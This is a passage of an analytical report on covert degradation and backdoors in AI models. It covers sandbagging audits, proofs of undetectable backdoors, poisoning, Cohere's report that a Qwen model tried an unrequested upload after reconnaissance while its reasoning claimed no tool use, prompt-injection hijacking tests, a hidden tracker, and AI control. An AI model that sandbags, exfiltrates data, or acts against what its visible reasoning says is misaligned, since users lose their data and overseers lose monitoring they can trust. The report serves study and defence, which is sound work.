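A later exercise was closer to covert degradation, and the auditors did worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some of which performed below their ability under certain conditions. The auditors could not reliably tell these from the others. Prompting did not help, because the underperforming models had been trained to imitate a weaker model, including its mistakes. Probes of the models' internal activity looked more promising but were not reliable.

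A little training worked best. A single correct demonstration of a task restored the sabotaged models' full performance. However, training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sabotage. This may not matter much to a customer who has the weights and only wants a better model, but it leaves an investigator with the same difficulty as Hirundo's retraining of Qwen3-Coder, which fixed the problem without identifying its cause.

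### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better tools will not let auditors find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve the loan" and "refuse it", can be given undetectable backdoors. This means that no test that finishes in a realistic time can tell the backdoored classifier from an honest one noticeably better than guessing would.

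The first of the two proofs concerns testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It relies on digital signatures, which are numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to see anything unusual. The proof works for any classifier. It mainly assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, an assumption that secure websites also depend on. The method does not hide the alteration from a tester who can open the model and recognise the part that checks signatures.

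The second version does cover testers who have the weights and even the training data. The saboteur uses the normal training procedure and data, and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. This resembles the suspicion that a random-looking constant in Dual_EC_DRBG came from a secret number. But the second proof covers only certain ways of training a classifier, known as learning over random features, where much of the model stays random and training adjusts the rest. It also assumes that some mathematical problems from modern cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

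Goldwasser and colleagues say their results are decisive against current ways of holding people accountable for models they train for others. That is true for the classifiers the results cover. The second proof does not extend to the large language models that write code, though nobody has shown that those models are safe from a similar attack.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a result that favours defenders when the saboteur can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the behaviour. If a model learns to recognise a secret trigger from a thousand such examples, a defender with a thousand labelled examples can run the same training and get a recogniser that is about as good. If the trigger is too complicated for the defender to learn this way, it was also too complicated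 for the model, so the backdoor never worked.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger that depended on a secret key. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the key was simple, and both improved with more examples, but neither did better than chance when the key was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

The two theorems do not conflict, because in Goldwasser and colleagues' second version the secret enters through the random numbers, not the labels. A saboteur can also write a secret directly into the weights, as in a 2024 construction that Kaneko cites. The defender in Kaneko's proof starts with examples of the trigger. Kaneko notes that a saboteur can make these examples hard to find, and that the theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger, not noticing that one exists.

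Kaneko's theorem covers a case close to that of an outsider who slips documents into a developer's training data. It would not protect a customer from covert degradation by a state that owns or commands the developer, because such a state can choose the random numbers, edit the weights or change the training procedure.

A cryptographic trigger would be awkward for this purpose, however, because someone has to put a valid signature into the input, and the interior ministry's programmers would not do that. If the saboteur wants the ministry's ordinary requests to produce weak code, the trigger has to be something those requests already contain, such as the ministry's name, and a tester can try that too. A saboteur who can add text to the requests before they reach the model avoids this problem, and the company that hosts the model can do so easily.

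### The Qwen upload

Theorems and laboratory models are of little help in investigating a suspicious event in a real product. For example, on 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. That would be spying rather than covert degradation, but both raise the question of whether somebody planted the behaviour or the model picked it up by accident.

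*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Cohere ran the model through a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule that detects an attack in which the program curl downloads a script, which then runs. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and read the network settings. It then tried to send a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address and check whether the upload had worked. Nothing left the test machine because Cohere had cut it off from the internet.

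Several things made the upload look like a backdoor. Nobody had asked for it, and its destination belonged to the cloud service of the model's own developer. The earlier steps resembled what an intruder does before stealing data. Just before acting, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, so a monitor that checked only the reasoning would have let it continue.

Cohere then looked for the cause by prefilling, or giving the model the beginning of its own command and letting it finish. In 23 to 36 percent of these completions, the model contacted an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys, which Cohere interpreted as an attempt to steal credentials. When the researchers added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent.

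The jump to 92 percent is also the best reason not to read much into these figures, because a model given half of a download command will naturally supply an address. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, notes that such tests cannot show how often the model would connect on its own. However, Cohere said the original attempt happened without prefilling.

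On 29 October the security company Check Point published its own investigation, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes (2026) summarises the results in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. Check Point gave the model Cohere's recorded command, cut off just before the destination, and had it complete the command 64 times. The completions contained 52 different destinations, some invalid and some apparently on the local machine.

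If every completion named one destination, the most common one appeared in at most 13 replays, a fifth of the total. That is hard to reconcile with a simple backdoor that sends data to a fixed address. A spy needs the data to reach an address the spy controls, and most of these would have been useless.

Check Point also replayed the episode from an earlier step, when the model was looking up which programs were available. Swapping the order of the program names curl and wget changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. This looks more like a model continuing the text it was given than a planted behaviour, though a planted behaviour could also be this fragile.

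Other details also point to confusion:

- The upload contained only a meaningless test string. The model had listed files and read network settings, but did not include either in what it tried to send.
- The storage address did not exist when VentureBeat checked it, according to Franzen, though it may have existed during Cohere's test.
- The model's reasoning referred to an earlier exchange that had never taken place. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that Cohere saw this fault in about 1 percent of the model's first answers, but could not connect it to the upload.
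- In Cohere's own completions, an Alibaba Cloud host was the most common destination, but there were also Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

The most popular explanation is that the model learned the habit in training. Developers train agents on practice machines, and Alibaba probably uses its own cloud for this. A model that has often moved files there might occasionally do so unasked. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that Ivan Zhang, a Cohere co-founder, said his company's own models had also picked up strange habits in training. Some critics thought instead that the model was testing its detection rule, but this is less convincing because the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by execution, and the model attempted an upload.

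AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Cohere itself could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells models to governments, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the incident, but it released the raw record and a script for others to examine. One sceptic who reviewed the record found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. The testing company Vals AI separately found no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China.

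The evidence favours confusion, but Wes notes that the replays all begin after the model has decided to use a tool. They show what it might do next, but they don't measure how often it makes that decision on a fresh task. Cohere put the rate of the behaviour at fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when Cohere ran the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule. A tester would need about 300,000 calls to have a 95 percent chance of seeing something that rare at least once. Sixty-four replays from the beginning of the task would almost certainly not have shown it.

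Nobody had published a comparison with other models. If American models also make stray uploads once in several hundred thousand calls, sometimes to Amazon's servers, the incident is evidence about AI agents in general. If only Qwen does it, Alibaba's training deserves more attention. The comparison would be expensive, but researchers could run it without Alibaba's help.

An accident can still be dangerous. Le Recul points out that someone else could claim an unused storage address and receive whatever a confused model sent there. Cohere calculated that a service handling ten million agent actions a week might see up to 100 attempts to send data to such an address. A customer can prevent these by blocking connections that the task does not require, without having to determine whether the attempts were intentional. No equally simple barrier exists against slightly weaker code, because the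 weakness is inside the program the customer asked for.

### What a hosted model hides from the tester

Check Point could replay the Qwen incident three days after Cohere announced it because anyone can download the model's weights. Microsoft's scanner and the probes would not work on a hosted model, since both need access to the model's internals. Cohere, which wanted to warn people about open-weight models, conceded that users of closed models have to take the developer's word that the model is safe.

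Customers can still run persona tests on a hosted model, but they cannot be sure the model stays the same. A test with 24,600 answers per group may take days, and the developer might update the service in the meantime. If the tester requests all the neutral programs on Monday and all the interior ministry's on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like discrimination. Sending the requests in random order solves that problem, but a second team that wants to repeat the test a year later may find that the original version is gone.

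The larger problem is that the developer may treat the tester differently from the target. In a persona test of an open-weight model, only the prompt text indicates who the customer is. A model's host also sees the account, payment details and network address. If the host degraded answers only for the interior ministry's account, a researcher who wrote "for the interior ministry" in a prompt from another account would get normal code and report no degradation.

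Developers already have reasons to tell their users apart. In 2026 a Chinese government platform warned that some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send information about users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* reports that the versions dated from April to June. Anthropic rejected the word "backdoor" and said the code was meant to identify prohibited access, unauthorised resellers and attempts to copy Claude. No public independent audit has shown that the code allowed remote control or the theft of source code. Nothing in the report suggests that the identified users got worse answers, but a developer would need a way to identify users in order to give some of them worse answers.

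A large persona test might trigger the altered answers it is meant to detect. Anthropic said it recognised distillers partly by variations of the same prompt that arrived tens of thousands of times, and a large persona test would produce a similar pattern. If a developer followed the American agencies' advice to alter the answers of suspected distillers, the tester could receive altered answers that no ordinary customer would see. Telling the developer about the test in advance would avoid this, but would also let a dishonest developer behave well until the test was over.

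The two ministries are in a better position than an outside researcher because they could each send the same tasks from their own accounts, over the same days and mixed in with their normal work, and compare the results. This would catch a difference whether it was based on the account or the prompt. They would still need about 635 programs each and an agreed definition of a flaw.

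## How governments have responded to foreign AI models

No government is known to have run a comparison like the one the two ministries could run. Most official responses to foreign AI models address other dangers, such as the loss of users' data. Some would protect a customer from covert degradation without detecting it.

### Bans on DeepSeek

The American campaign against DeepSeek began with worries about data. In a report quoted by CyberScoop, the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". Banning the app deals with that problem, but a downloaded copy of the model can still write worse code for some customers, even though it sends DeepSeek no data.

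Congress went further in December 2025 and banned DeepSeek's AI from the Defense Department in the annual defence act. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has passed through this yearly act, as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The act gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese fund behind it (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). Contractors may not use it in their work for the department. The secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and mission-critical work. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025) reports that the act also prohibits intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek.

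Tests published since then suggest that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder poses a greater risk to American agencies than DeepSeek's models do. In Booz Allen's study, Qwen3-Coder was the model with the large increase in vulnerable code for a US agency, but the mandatory ban does not cover Alibaba. The act only tells the secretary to consider excluding AI from other companies based in China if it poses a risk to national security. It also leaves unclear whether a product that another company builds on DeepSeek's weights counts as AI "developed by" DeepSeek. Because the act covers Pentagon computers, it does not protect the Tibetan and Uyghur groups in CrowdStrike's tests.

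Two bills would cover the whole federal government. The narrower is Representative Darin LaHood's No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Its aim seems to have been at least partly met by October 2026. That month, according to SecurityWeek, China defended DeepSeek after the United States banned the company's AI from government systems.

Senators from both parties introduced the broader No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025 (Jamison, 2025, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Ban Government Use of Foreign Adversary AI Tools*). The bill would stop federal agencies from buying or operating models from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, PYMNTS reports. In November 2026, two House committees were still recommending a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, which suggests that the bill had not yet become law.

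### The House inquiry into American companies

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China had spent seven months investigating private companies that use Chinese models. The first letters went to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). The committees asked why the companies had chosen these models and what contact they'd had with the developers. They later questioned the food delivery company DoorDash too.

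The answers show how widely companies use these models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committees accepted that running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. The main remaining security question is how the model itself behaves, and tests of Qwen's code reveal little about how well it summarises a guest's complaint.

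In their final report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) come close to describing covert degradation. Their fifth finding is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the evidence includes independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. The committees say they reviewed company records, including internal evaluations, and held briefings and roundtables, but they do not mention running their own tests. Their evidence for this finding therefore seems no stronger than the studies by private companies, unless the report's classified annex contains better evidence.

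The report's twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and evaluating the models systematically (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The ban would have kept Qwen3-Coder away from federal contractors, which the defence act does not do. It would also exclude Kimi, which did best in Booz Allen's test.

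The chairmen want to act early because of what happened with Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the two companies' network equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model can be harder to trace than a radio mast, since companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. If someone discovered a trigger in Qwen, a company in DoorDash's position might have to keep using the model for months.

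### What CAISI has tested

The job of testing Chinese models belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that has since been renamed CAISSI. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. It also has to assess "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Covert degradation would fit that description. CAISI published five evaluations between September 2025 and July 2026:

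| Models | Published | What CAISI examined |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, resistance to attacks, political answers, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, political answers in four languages, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | July 2026 | Ability, resistance to attacks, refusal of dangerous requests |
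| Kimi K3, with the UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Hacking ability, refusal of hacking tasks |

None of the five describes a test for covert degradation.

CAISI's best-known result comes from a test in which it had models act as agents that carry out tasks for a user, and placed malicious instructions in their way. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow those instructions. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. This is a good reason not to give such an agent access to a company's mailbox. But it is a general weakness that exposes every customer, and any criminal who can get a message in front of the agent can exploit it. Not all Chinese models share it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly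 available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

CAISI came closest to a persona test when it asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in several languages. It found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. This difference between groups of users was in political opinions, which readers can recognise, rather than in the quality of work.

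The other evaluations were very unlikely to reveal a trigger by accident. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and a model that gives worse answers only to one customer would get its normal score on all of them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well Kimi K3 could attack other people's software, not whether it writes safe software for its own users.

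CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek comparison models on its own servers, and warned that tests of the developers' hosted services might give different results.

A persona test would not be a large addition. One of CAISI's regular benchmarks contains 489 real programming problems. Running each problem once for each of two customers would give enough answers to detect a gap as large as the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet. CAISI would have to add a check for security holes, because the benchmark only measures whether the code works.

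CAISI may have done such tests without publishing them. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The essay proposes $60 million a year for regular testing. It also lists backdoors among the things testers can measure, which is too optimistic given how the auditors fared in the British exercise with sabotaged models.

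Federal purchasing may be a better place to look for covert degradation, because a buyer, unlike an outside researcher, can test from a real agency's account. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI during procurement.

### China's warning about Claude Code

China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry oversees, issued a warning about Claude Code on 8 July 2026. The warning used the term "security backdoor" for code that could report users' locations and identities to Anthropic, and advised organisations to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026).

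Researchers had already found the code. *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) reports that the code flagged users by their time zone and by signs of a proxy connection, then recorded the result in steganographic markers, which hide information inside something that looks ordinary. Anthropic confirmed that it had hidden the code in the tool to combat distillation, and a member of the Claude Code team called it an experiment. The company also pointed out that users in China were never supposed to have the product, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026).

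The Chinese charge was about data sent back to Anthropic and did not include giving Chinese users worse answers. Claude Code runs partly on the user's computer, so a developer could take the program apart and find the tracker. That method would not have detected worse answers, because the model runs on Anthropic's servers, and a rule there that weakened some users' code would have left no trace in the program.

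Alibaba acted before the government did. In early July it told employees that it would ban Claude Code from 10 July because of "back-door risks". Weeks earlier, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its models, so the ban was also part of a commercial dispute. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that analysts expect Alibaba's competing tool, Qoder, to benefit, along with ByteDance's Trae, Tencent's CodeBuddy and Zhipu's ZCode. Cai Peng, a Beijing lawyer quoted in *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026), expected more Chinese companies to abandon foreign tools, partly for security and partly because of the country's "strategic imperative" to become self-reliant.

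The state-run Global Times drew the same lesson in its editorial *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (People's Daily Online, 2026). The newspaper asked why Anthropic had not told users openly if it only wanted to prevent abuse. That question is fair, and American critics had asked much the same one a month earlier about the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5. The editorial's claim that Western politicians had never produced solid evidence against Chinese models was less fair. CrowdStrike had published evidence eight months before, though it had serious gaps, and CAISI's hijacking results were stronger.

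### Do bans serve security or trade?

In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese experts called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Statements by American officials give this objection some support. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". The House committees headed their first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative", and they admit that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

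A ban that helps domestic companies can also respond to a real danger. Just Security cites the June 2024 American ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Commerce Department reasoned that because Russian law compelled Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services, its access to customers' computers was an unacceptable risk however well the software worked. This argument does not require proof of sabotage. That matters because proof of covert degradation may take decades to emerge, as it did for Crypto AG's customers. CNAS (2026) adds that dependence on Chinese systems can spread security weaknesses even without any action by Beijing.

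This reply works well for a ministry that handles secrets but less well for a food delivery company. Its supporters are American, but a foreign government could also use it to exclude American models, citing the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic or the September advisory on altering the answers given to distillers.

An article in Just Security also calls for restrictions, but only after published tests, because a ban without evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies. CAISI's results suggest that a government can test foreign products without simply promoting its own. Its first evaluation found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, but by May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. On its own, the public evidence of worse code for particular customers justifies a careful independent test of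 Qwen3-Coder more easily than a ban on every Chinese model. Governments that want broader bans have to justify them by citing other dangers or the Kaspersky argument.

### Auditors, records and protected training

Assurance measures are meant to show that a developer has behaved properly, so that customers do not have to infer it from its model's answers. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six American companies have to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

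An auditor with access to internal decisions could have found something like the hidden limit in Fable 5, because Anthropic's staff designed it deliberately, but there would be no such decision to find behind an association that a model learned by accident. The value of the audits depends largely on what the auditors have to check, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the hiring deadline. The companies also choose their own auditors, which encourages the shopping around for easy evaluators that Ross Anderson described. The six companies include no Chinese developer. A foreign ministry that fears a secret American order to degrade its answers may not be much reassured by audits arranged with the American government.

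The House committees propose a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. Such records are needed, since the public learned that Cursor's main model relied on one from Moonshot only after an independent developer identified it. Without them, a contractor may unknowingly break a ban on Chinese models. But a label showing a model's origin would not have revealed that Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for some customers. Just Security calls labels meaningless without public evaluations to give them context. That is a little harsh, since a buyer has to know which model is in a product before looking up its test results.

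Banerjee and Aarne would extend the records to training. They want developers to document their training data and its sources, restrict access to their systems, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. They cite a 2025 example in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained R1 on that text, which let users get past the model's safety rules. Good records might not have stopped this, but they would have helped DeepSeek trace the behaviour to its source and find other models trained on the same text.

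These protections work best when the developer is the victim. If a state owns or commands the developer, the same people may keep the logs and carry out an order to sabotage the model. Even then, records that outsiders could inspect would make sabotage riskier, because someone would have to falsify them. Such records would also help an innocent developer explain a gap like the one in Qwen3-Coder's code.

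The United States cannot compel Alibaba to keep such records, but it can refuse to buy AI models that come without them. The defence act already requires new security standards for AI that the military buys, according to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*. Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST write voluntary guidance, which could later become binding through government contracts. Just Security notes that one NIST guideline on protecting sensitive information began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts.

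They also want teams from the intelligence agencies to test how well American developers protect their systems, which could expose weaknesses that a company's own staff missed. But an agency that finds a way into a developer's training system might prefer to keep it secret, as the NOBUS approach allows. That risk would be lower if the teams had to keep written records, like those NIST now requires for standards, and report every weakness to the developer.

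Their last line of defence, which they call AI control, is to monitor what a model does, since a customer may never be certain about the model itself. For a coding assistant, that would mean checking every program it writes before use, whoever the customer is. A reviewer would probably notice a missing login check, though subtler flaws might get through. But the reviewer does not have to guess what triggers the flaws, and the customer can fix a flaw without knowing whether anyone planted it.
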